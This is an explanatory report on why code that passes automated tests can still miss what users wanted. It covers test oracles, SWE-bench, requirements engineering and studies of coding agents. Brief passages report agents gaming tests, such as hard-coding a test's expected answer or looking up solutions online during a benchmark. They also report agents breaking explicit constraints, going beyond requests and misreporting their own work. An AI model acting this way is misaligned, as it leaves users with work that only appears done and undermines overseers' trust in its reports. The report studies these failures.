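# Gaps between what automated tests check and what users intended

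## What do automated tests check, and what can they miss?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a software task over many steps. People ask it to fix a bug or add a feature, and they usually judge the result by automated tests, which are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and report pass or fail. Tests are fast and cheap to run, and they can check far more code than anyone could by hand. But they cover only part of the user's intent, which is everything the user wants from the software, whether or not they said so. Code can therefore pass every test and still not be what the user wanted.

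### What an agent does with a test

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. A program surrounding the model sends it the user's request and some instructions. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user.

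A coding agent runs tests through a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The agent often stops once the tests pass. For longer runs, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends stop conditions that a machine can check, such as the number of tests passed. A second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or the agent runs out of turns. Nothing in this arrangement prompts the agent to keep working on something the tests don't check.

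A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as a function, and can be only a few lines long. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on how Google tests its software, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. An end-to-end test runs the whole system and checks the result without examining the system's internals. For a bill-splitting app, it might open the app, enter the cost of a dinner and check the amount next to each name. End-to-end tests catch faults that arise between components, but *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?* (Bender, 2016) warns that they are slower, take more work to maintain and more often fail for no good reason. Google aims for roughly 80% unit tests, 15% tests of a few components together and 5% end-to-end tests.

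At Google, the engineer who writes a piece of code almost always writes its unit tests too. Graves writes in *Larger Testing* that unit tests therefore cover the behaviours and inputs that this engineer anticipated, while users mostly report problems that nobody anticipated. An end-to-end test exercises more of the code, but a person still has to choose the inputs and expected outputs.

### Who decides what the right answer is

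Researchers call whatever decides whether an output is right a test oracle. The simplest kind is an expected value written into a test, like the −3 in the calculator test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling the behaviour people want from wrong behaviour for a given input. Generating more inputs doesn't solve it, because even if a program produces a million bills to split, somebody still has to know what the shares should be.

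Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle D as a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. Because D is partial, it returns no verdict for some records. They compare it with an imaginary oracle, the ground truth G, which covers every case and always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, written D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, written G(a) ⇒ D(a). Except for trivial programs, nobody has G. The calculator test agrees with G about one subtraction and gives no verdict on any other, so it is a mistake to treat its result as a verdict on the whole calculator.

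Some oracles work without any knowledge of what a program is for. A crash is nearly always a fault, so a tool can look for crashes in almost any software. Most faults are less obvious, and when no specification or earlier version of the program can show whether its behavior is correct, a person has to judge. That person may know expectations, norms and facts about the field that nobody wrote down.

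### From a merged code change to a scored task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks for coding agents follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which was built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss their projects. A user files an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. A programmer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then merges the change into the project or rejects it.

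Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after the rest of each change, and kept as tasks the 2,294 pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix. It does not receive the programmer's solution or the tests that came with it, so these tests are hidden. After the agent submits its edit, the scoring program runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix and should still pass, a median of 51 per task. The task counts as resolved only if all these tests pass, and the agent's pass rate is the percentage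 of tasks it resolves.

In about 60% of the tasks, a single test determines whether the agent has fixed the issue itself. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the scoring uses only the test files that the original pull request modified, so behaviour covered by the project's other test files can go unchecked. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that tests can also reject good solutions. Because the tests come from one programmer's fix, they can depend on incidental choices, such as which functions exist and what inputs they take, and an equally good solution with a different design then fails.

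The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts how later benchmarks added other programming languages, images and longer tasks. One later benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks from the original collection. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how software engineers reviewed the candidate tasks by hand and removed those with overly restrictive tests or underspecified issues, meaning issues that several materially different programs would satisfy. Removing underspecified issues makes the scores fairer, since an agent should not fail for guessing differently from the original programmer. But it also removes the tasks in which the main work is figuring out what the user meant. Brand and Denain (2025) similarly note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the remaining issues are clearer than the requests most engineers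 face.

### A bill that loses a cent

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly, and the only test checks that 90 split among three people gives 30 each. The agent's function divides the total by the number of people and rounds to the nearest cent. The test passes and runs every line of the function, so a tool that measures code coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, reports 100%.

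Then the user enters a bill of 100.00. The function returns 33.33 three times, which totals 99.99, one cent short. For 200.00 it returns 66.67 three times, one cent too much. With three people, the shares add up only if the bill in cents is divisible by three. About two in three bills come out wrong, but the test happens to use one that divides evenly.

The user assumed that the shares would add up to the bill and didn't think to say so. This is an unstated requirement, a condition the user needs met but did not express. A requirement is stated if the request or its visible tests express it. Requirements engineering, the study of how to find out what software should do, has long dealt with unstated requirements. The agent here made an honest miss, meaning that it attempted the task but overlooked something nobody had told it. Deliberately exploiting a test, for instance by returning 30 whenever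 the bill is 90, is a different problem with different remedies.

### Why several programs always fit

The rounding program is one of many that pass the test. Each program below returns 30.00 three times for a bill of 90.00.

| What the program does | Result for 100.00 among three | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds each share to the nearest cent | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33 | 99.99 |
| Rounds each share up | 33.34, 33.34, 33.34 | 100.02 |
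| Gives the odd cent to the first person | 33.34, 33.33, 33.33 | 100.00 |
| Gives the odd cent to the last person | 33.33, 33.33, 33.34 | 100.00 |
| Reports the odd cent separately | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33, with 0.01 left over | 100.00 |

Adding test examples rules out more programs, but never narrows them to one while any input remains untested. If one program passes all the tests, a second program that behaves differently only on an untested input will pass too.

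Testing every input is rarely possible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, checking all of them does prove it correct.

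Bill splitting comes close to that exception, but this helps little. Bills of up to 1,000.00 split among three people can take 100,000 different amounts, which a computer could run through very quickly. However, someone has to supply the right answer for each amount, which is the oracle problem again. A general rule can replace the list of answers: the shares must total the bill and differ by at most one cent. This rule catches the lost cent for every amount, but many different functions satisfy it. Of the 100,000 amounts, 66,667 do not divide evenly, and for each of these, any of the three people could pay the share that differs from the other two. The rule therefore allows 3^66,667 different functions, nearly all of them absurd and only a handful sensible.

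Something other than the examples must therefore determine which program is chosen. Researchers faced this problem long before coding agents, in programming by example, where a user supplies a few inputs with the desired outputs and the software finds a program that fits. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, does this for text. From one or two reformatted phone numbers, it infers how to reformat the rest. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, write that such systems handle sets of up to 10^50 candidate programs. FlashFill ranks the candidates and takes the best, which they say helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) warns that a ranking that favours short and simple programs can pick one the user did not intend, as in the bill example, where the simplest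 sensible program loses the cent.

### Four cases that need different repairs

When a test result and a user's judgement disagree, the test may be wrong. For example, a test for splitting 100.00 three ways might expect 33.33 each because its author divided 100 by 3 on a calculator. Those shares total 99.99, so a function that loses the cent would pass and one that keeps it would fail. There are no tests for the tests, as Bender observes, so a person has to review them.

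Benchmarks have the same weakness. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading agents had solved. Applying a deliberately strict standard, they judged 14 invalid. In one, the issue describes a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. That verdict is debatable, because a careful programmer who fixed the hours would probably check the minutes too, so the test could be considered fair even though the issue doesn't mention minutes.

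In the bill example as first told, the test is correct but incomplete. Splitting 90 among three people does give 30 each. A second test that splits 100.00 and checks whether the shares add up to the bill would have exposed the fault. That test takes a minute to write, but someone has to think of it.

Other needs are harder to check with automated tests. The user may want everyone at the table to see at a glance who owes what. A test can check that each name appears on the screen next to an amount, but you have to watch people to find out whether they grasp it at a glance. According to Bender, Google has the same problem with its own products, so it pays people to run real searches and record their impressions of the results, and it often relies on human judgement for the sound and picture quality of calls.

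Finally, the user may not have formed a view. Most people who ask for a bill splitter have never considered who should pay the odd cent. Existing software handles this in several ways. In the app Tricount, one of three people sharing 100 pays 33.34 and the others pay 33.33. Its competitor Splitwise told a user who had reported inaccurate shares that it assigned extra pennies at random. A money-handling library documented on gem.sh gives them by default to whoever comes first in the list. The investment firm Betterment ranks the parties by the fraction of a cent each loses to rounding down, according to its *A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation*, but in an equal split those fractions are all the same, so the parties tie. Zarpay's *Splitting and allocation*, the manual of another library, has the program return the remainder separately, because silently giving it to the first recipients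 "hides a business decision".

All five account for the cent, but they differ over where it should go. Barr and colleagues' definition of ground truth assumes that a right answer exists, but here there is none until the user chooses one. Le and colleagues found that people inspecting automatically written programs were similarly unsure what they wanted in unusual cases that their data had not yet contained. A test that requires 33.34 for the first person can preserve the user's decision once it has been made. Before then, the test would only reject programs that the user might have liked just as well. An agent that repairs the missing cent has to put it somewhere, so it settles a question that the user has not yet considered.

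## What does requirements engineering say about needs that nobody states?

On larger software projects, a requirements analyst's job is to find out what the customer wants and write it down for the programmers. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* is the source of the field's most widely accepted theory. It explains how software can fully match its description and still fail the customer.

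### Requirements and specifications

For Zave and Jackson, a requirement is a condition on the world outside the computer. Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing ...". *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. The turnstile's software can lock or unlock the barrier, and it receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when someone enters.

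A specification describes what the machine should do, using only events the machine shares with its surroundings. It can constrain only the events the machine controls and depend only on what has already happened. The software can't make a visitor pay, so the specification has to achieve the zoo's aim by locking the barrier at the right times.

Even this small request doesn't say whether visitors can insert several coins before anyone enters. A programmer might build a turnstile that takes one coin, admits one visitor and waits for the next coin. That would inconvenience teachers who bring a class and want to put all the coins in first. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins. A test in which visitors pay and enter one at a time would pass whether or not the turnstile accepts several coins in advance.

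Getting from the specification to the requirement also takes some facts about the world. Nobody gets in without pushing the barrier, for instance, and a locked barrier doesn't move. Such facts make up the domain knowledge, K. With S for the specification and R for the requirements, *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) gives Zave and Jackson's formula as:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. S must also be consistent with K, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

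### A handbrake that releases itself

In an example from van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a controller releases a car's handbrake so that the driver doesn't have to. Slightly simplified, the three parts are:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| R | The handbrake releases exactly when the driver wants to start. |
| S | The controller releases the brake exactly when the motor signal reads "up". |
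| K | The signal reads "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it exactly when wanting to start. |

If K is true, R follows. But a car's motor also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the controller may release the brake although the driver has not touched the pedal. The controller has met S, but R has failed because K was false. Tests that send the controller a motor signal and check the brake command would pass, however many were run. To prevent the failure, somebody has to think of the air conditioning during design. The designers could then make an exception for it, or have the driver press a button instead.

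Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the question of whether software serves its purpose into four checks:

- whether the program meets its specification
- whether the specification and the domain knowledge together give the stated requirements
- whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements
- whether they found all the relevant facts about the domain

Automated tests mainly help with the first check. The last two always involve judgement, since people can disagree about what is true of the world. Easterbrook illustrates this with a 1993 plane crash in Warsaw. In a simplified version, the software allowed reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, only while the wheels were turning. This assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway. The plane touched down lightly on a wet runway, reverse thrust did not engage in time, and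 the plane overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Testing the software against its specification would not have exposed the false assumption, which was one of several causes of the crash.

K can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens with a password. The same program, with the same tests, may keep strangers out of an office but not out of a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them.

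Precise language doesn't remove the problem. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) quotes a dialogue from the 1997 paper in which Able writes a logical rule that anyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enrol. Able replies that "student" means anyone enrolled in a course. That makes the rule true by definition, so a programmer can't use it to find out whom the university regards as a student.

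### What customers know and don't say

Customers often have the missing facts but don't pass them on, and researchers call this tacit knowledge. According to Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, everyday conversation depends on it because spelling everything out would be tedious, but it causes confusion when the two sides don't share an understanding of what they leave out. *Unknown knowns* (2011) explains that customers may see an advantage in keeping quiet, fail to realise that a fact matters, struggle to put it into words or not even realise that they know it.

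Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied how tacit knowledge comes out. In 34 simulated interviews, 7 software engineers and 11 experts in fields such as medicine and art history described software they wanted. The same analyst conducted every interview and marked 232 phrases as ambiguous. For example, the art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method". The analyst didn't know the term, asked about it, and learned how art historians use a painter's earlier works to decide who painted a picture.

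Nearly all the ambiguities led to something useful. With the software engineers, 59% revealed a requirement that the customer had assumed was understood. With the other experts, 61% revealed a fact about their field. Another 16% with the software engineers and 12% with the other experts revealed something that neither side had known was missing, which researchers call an unknown unknown. In one case, a mechanical engineer wanted software that would comply with a purchasing rule but turned out not to know what the rule required. Ferrari and colleagues offer these percentages as information rather than proof, since they judged the outcomes themselves and one of them was the analyst.

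Misunderstandings are more dangerous when nobody notices them. An expert in public administration used the word "program" for an administrative office, and an analyst who took it to mean software might have no reason to ask. A coding agent runs the same risk whenever a request has a plausible reading that the user didn't intend. If the agent adopts that reading, it will probably base its tests on it too.

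### Qualities, and features noticed only when missing

Functional requirements describe what software does. *Software Requirements*, a chapter in the software engineering guide SWEBOK, gives formatting text as an example. Quality requirements, also called non-functional requirements, concern how well the software works, including its speed, security and usability. They fit Zave and Jackson's formula less easily because R must either follow or not follow, while qualities such as speed come in degrees.

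An engineer can turn a quality into a yes-or-no condition, such as a requirement that a page load within two seconds. A test of that condition treats 1.9 seconds and 0.2 seconds alike. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) argues that such conditions lose the comparison between better and worse designs, and that restoring it means changing the formula. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) had already defended the formula against a similar complaint about optional and preferred requirements. It argues that preferences matter while people are choosing the requirements, and that everything they choose is then compulsory. That defence works once somebody has made the choice, but users who ask a coding agent for a "fast" page usually haven't.

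People also don't reliably mention the needs that matter most to them. In the 1980s, Noriaki Kano, a Japanese specialist in product quality, and his colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people say how they would feel if a product had a certain feature and how they would feel if it didn't. Some features delight people when present but don't bother them when absent. Others make people more or less satisfied depending on how well the product performs. Must-be features go unnoticed when present and annoy people when missing.

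Having the shares add up to the bill is a must-be feature of a bill splitter, because nobody praises the tool for it. People take such features for granted, so they can easily leave them out of a request. An agent that judges a feature's importance by how much the user wrote about it will tend to neglect them.

### How analysts find missing needs

Analysts have several techniques for finding missing needs, a task they call elicitation. In *Requirements elicitation*, Sutcliffe and Sawyer review these techniques by how well people already know the need, and they consider tacit knowledge one of the unsolved problems.

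Interviews are the most common technique for gathering requirements. They work best for things the customer knows and can describe when asked. Ferrari and colleagues found it useful to summarise what the customer had just said, because this exposed misunderstandings where the two sides had seemed to agree.

Observation is a good way to find knowledge that people use but cannot describe. In *Knowns and unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied software for maritime surveyors, who inspect ships. They held 9 interviews and spent more than 80 hours watching prospective users. They concluded that observation is costly but reveals essential information.

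Scenarios, concrete stories about how someone would use the software, are good for exposing goals and exceptions. One of Ferrari and colleagues' customers was a physician who wanted software to help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions. The stated aim was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. When the analyst asked for typical cases, the physician described doctors prescribing an antihistamine to patients who needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this didn't fit the stated aim. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said that the main aim was to help doctors recognise whether a condition could be severe.

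An analyst can look for false domain knowledge in a similar way. Van Lamsweerde recommends denying an assumption and then searching for circumstances in which the denial would be true. For example, if the assumption is that the motor speeds up only when someone presses the pedal, the analyst looks for other causes, such as the air conditioner starting on a hot day.

Prototypes help with needs that customers have not yet formed. Easterbrook writes that users who see an early version usually think of new things they want, and that most people didn't know they needed a camera in their phone until they saw one. A draft screen that charges one diner 33.34 and the others 33.33 would probably prompt a discussion about the extra cent that an interview would not.

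### How often missing requirements cause trouble

The best evidence on how common these problems are comes from surveys. For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) surveyed companies in ten countries, usually with one respondent per company. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to take part in the survey, known as NaPiRE, 228 finished it. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

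| Problem | In the top five | Named as a major cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract to have one meaning | 76 (33%) | 28 |

Incomplete or hidden requirements appeared in more top-five lists than any other problem, and about 19% of all respondents named them as a major cause of failure. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016), a follow-up analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers, found that common causes included inexperience and a lack of domain knowledge (the K in Zave and Jackson's formula).

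These are opinions rather than measurements of projects, and almost a third of the respondents were in Brazil. Still, a 2018 Project Management Institute survey, which covered many industries and had a different design, found something similar. *Req-Space* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents to that survey chose inaccurate requirements gathering as one of up to three primary causes of project failure. Neither figure can serve as an error rate for coding agents, but both suggest that missing requirements are a common problem even for teams that can talk to the customer.

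### How a coding agent's position differs

Coding agents have the same trouble. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 software projects and found an average of 4.53 unstated points per task that a programmer would need to know. In one task, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complains that it strips spaces from tab-separated files even when that option is off. The user doesn't mention that comma-separated files must keep working as before.

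Three agents, each tested with six models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The most common obstacle was failure to recover implicit requirements, which was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the implicit points from the original programmer's accepted fix, so some of those points may reflect that programmer's choices rather than anyone's needs.

Analysts have better means of filling such gaps than agents do. They may have weeks for a project, can talk to the people who will use the software as well as those who pay for it, and remember what went wrong last time. An agent typically hears from one person, in writing, and can start work within seconds. It has the request, the project's files and any notes from earlier sessions. It can't spend 80 hours on a ship, and it won't notice when a physician hesitates.

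Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied conversations between clients and freelancers about software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came up later, on average 69.2% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest after that. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to write code, but an agent that asks all its questions at the start could easily miss the later ones. In the benchmark built from these jobs, a language model plays the client and answers from a complete list of requirements. Even so, the best agent fully satisfied the acceptance tests in only 67 of 100 tasks. Real clients have no such list, and some of what they need will occur to them only when they see the software.

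Agents also have some advantages over an analyst. A language model has learned from texts about far more fields than any one person could study, so it would probably have recognised the connoisseurship method. It can build a prototype in minutes, which makes it easy to show users something and watch for objections. It can also question its own assumptions, as van Lamsweerde recommends, without taking up anyone's time. But it can't work out how a particular zoo handles school groups from general knowledge of turnstiles.

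## How often does code that passes its tests fall short of what was wanted?

Researchers have studied this question in three ways. Some asked maintainers whether they would accept changes that had passed the tests. Some removed requirements from programming problems and checked whether models met them anyway. Others read the logs of real sessions and counted the users' complaints. The figures differ widely because each method counts something different, and none is a general error rate for coding agents.

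### Changes that pass the tests and fail the review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written changes to the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so each had hidden tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written. METR told them that some of the changes under review came from people but not which ones, though they may have recognised a few. All 47 pass the hidden tests, and the projects had already merged them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers have different tastes and a project's standards change over the years, so even a good change can fail a review.

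METR therefore treats 68% as the score a competent human would get, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%. Test pass rates need no adjustment, because the human changes all pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, the two gaps imply that of every 100 AI changes, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23, or about 33 after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the changes that pass.

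The baseline comes from only 47 changes and could easily be ten points off. If the true figure were 58%, the gap would shrink to about 18 points, and if it were 78%, the gap would grow to about 28. METR also counted every AI change that failed the tests as a rejection, so the real gap is smaller than reported if maintainers would have accepted some of those changes. These uncertainties are not enough to eliminate the gap, which appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

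The rejected changes didn't do the main thing the issue asked for, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they ignored the project's conventions. The person who filed the issue would probably notice a missing function or a new bug, but might never find out about the poor quality. Maintainers care about quality because they will have to read and change the code for years. Part of the gap METR found therefore comes from what maintainers want, which the person who filed the issue may not have thought about.

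The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and many of the rejected changes were close. Counting every change that was more than 80% of the way there as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8.

METR also converted the results into task lengths. When the tests are used to judge its code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That figure falls to about 8 minutes when maintainers judge the code. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but METR is confident that the difference between them is large. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing, because the apparent widening with newer models mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

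The agents had one attempt at each task and got no feedback. Human contributors normally get comments on a change that isn't good enough and then revise it, so METR compared the agents' first drafts with human work that had already been through review. An agent that could read the maintainers' objections might address many of them in minutes.

Counting how many agent-written pull requests real projects merge would be easier, but the result is hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 of them. Some rejections had to do with how the project organises its work, others had no recorded reason, and some of the merged changes had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits. METR's experiment avoids much of this problem because the maintainers judged each change as it stood.

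Maintainers also miss problems in the code they merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 agent-written pull requests after maintainers merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. For example, if 10% of the human-written ones needed a fix, about 15% of the agent-written ones would. The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the rest when they were merged.

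### Newer models

All five models in METR's experiment are more than a year old, and METR lists no repeat with newer models among its *Notes* up to mid-November 2026. The closest to a repeat is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote criteria for judging code changes, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and the maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. Others concern qualities such as readability. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Automated tests check some criteria, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, checks others.

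In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the printed output could catch the problem. The maintainer still made it a blocker, because if somebody later changes the function, say to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

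Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a short description by a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers a revision that also gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, the maintainers' standards became stricter and the tasks larger:

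| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The share of the changes that maintainers would merge is probably higher than the top score of 45.5%. A change that clears every blocker can score at most 100%, and many score less, so at least 45.5% of the attempts must have cleared them all. The score also doesn't show how many of the failures had passed ordinary tests. Cognition writes that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The scores are consistent with that, but Cognition chose the tasks for their difficulty, and the scores don't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed.

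### Requirements removed on purpose

Maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides missed unstated requirements. To isolate this cause, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 short Python problems from a public benchmark and wrote a full description of each. They then deleted one or more requirements from each description and wrote a hidden test for each deleted requirement. The model received the shortened description and one visible test.

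Their measure, the intent violation rate, considers only solutions that pass the visible test:

intent violation rate = (solutions that pass the visible test but fail at least one hidden test) / (solutions that pass the visible test)

The full description of one problem describes a function that returns the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened request is "Return the unique elements in a list." In the visible test, the input is [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] and the correct output is [-2, 4, 6]. Because the input is already in order, a function that removes repeats without sorting will pass. In the hidden test, the input is [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3] and the correct output is [-2, 0, 3, 5]. The same function returns [-2, 0, 5, 3] and fails.

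Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every problem. For this problem, every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden test, so both models had a violation rate of 1. Haing and colleagues calculated the rate for each problem and averaged the results, excluding the few problems in which no solution passed the visible test.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
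| Solutions that passed the visible test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Average intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems with a rate of exactly 0 or 1 | 45 of 47 | 42 of 46 |

The difference between the models could be chance, given how few problems there were. The rate also depends on how many requirements the researchers removed, because a solution counts as a violation if it fails even one. When each hidden check is counted separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions failed about 34% of them and GPT-4.1's failed about 37%.

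The last row shows that for nearly every problem, either all of a model's solutions met the hidden requirements or none did. Haing and colleagues infer that the violations are systematic, since random slips would have produced many problems with one or two bad solutions out of five. Running the model again is therefore unlikely to help, and if five solutions agree, they may all rest on the same wrong guess.

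### Guesses that nobody could have made

The clustering doesn't show that the models are bad at guessing, though. A requirement that no one could guess would also produce a rate of 1 every time, and a requirement that ordinary code happens to meet would produce a rate of 0. The benchmark contains both:

| What the request said | What it left out | Solutions that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Return the unique elements in a list | Sort them in ascending order | All |
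| Return the prime factors of an integer | List them in ascending order | None |
| Return a sorted copy of a list of numbers | Sort in descending order if the first and last numbers add up to an even number | All |
| Swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged | If there are no letters, return the text reversed | All |

The first two problems both leave out the requirement that the output be in ascending order. The usual way to factor a number tries 2, then 3, and so on upwards, so the factors come out in order anyway. Removing repeats from a list does not also sort it. The models therefore got credit for inferring the user's intent on the factoring problem but not on the list problem, although they may not have accounted for order in either.

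In the last problem, a user who enters "1234" would expect "1234" back, because the request says to leave other characters alone. The hidden test passes only if the code returns "4321". A programmer who returned that without being told to would seem to have made a mistake. The rule about even sums is just as arbitrary. These failures aren't evidence of how well a model infers intent, because the model lacked the information it needed.

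Sorting the unique elements is a more debatable case. Someone listing the postcodes in a customer file might want them in order, but someone removing duplicates from a playlist wouldn't want it alphabetized. A careful programmer might sort the list, ask, or mention in the reply that the order is unchanged, but only sorting would pass the test.

Haing and colleagues checked their tests by running a reference solution for each problem, and after they repaired some faulty tests, every reference solution passed. But the reference solutions follow the full description, so this confirms that someone who knows all the requirements can pass. It doesn't show how well anyone could do with the shortened request. Giving the shortened requests to human programmers would have helped to distinguish failures caused by poor inference from those caused by missing information.

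So the violation rate mixes the two, and somebody had removed something from every problem it covers, which means it can't be the share of ordinary requests that go wrong. The full descriptions also reflect one person's idea of what each problem's author wanted, as Haing and colleagues acknowledge. And the models had no surrounding project to search, where a real agent might have found, for example, that every other function returns sorted lists.

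### Complaints in real sessions

In real work, developers can object when an agent doesn't do what they wanted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had published their logs. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained about what it had done. It then rechecked the 29,896 episodes it had found and discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

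The model also labelled what went wrong in each episode. Some episodes have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
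| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents misread 27% of requests. There were about 4,300 misreadings, or roughly one for every five sessions, and about 6,200 broken constraints, or three for every ten sessions. Some sessions had several.

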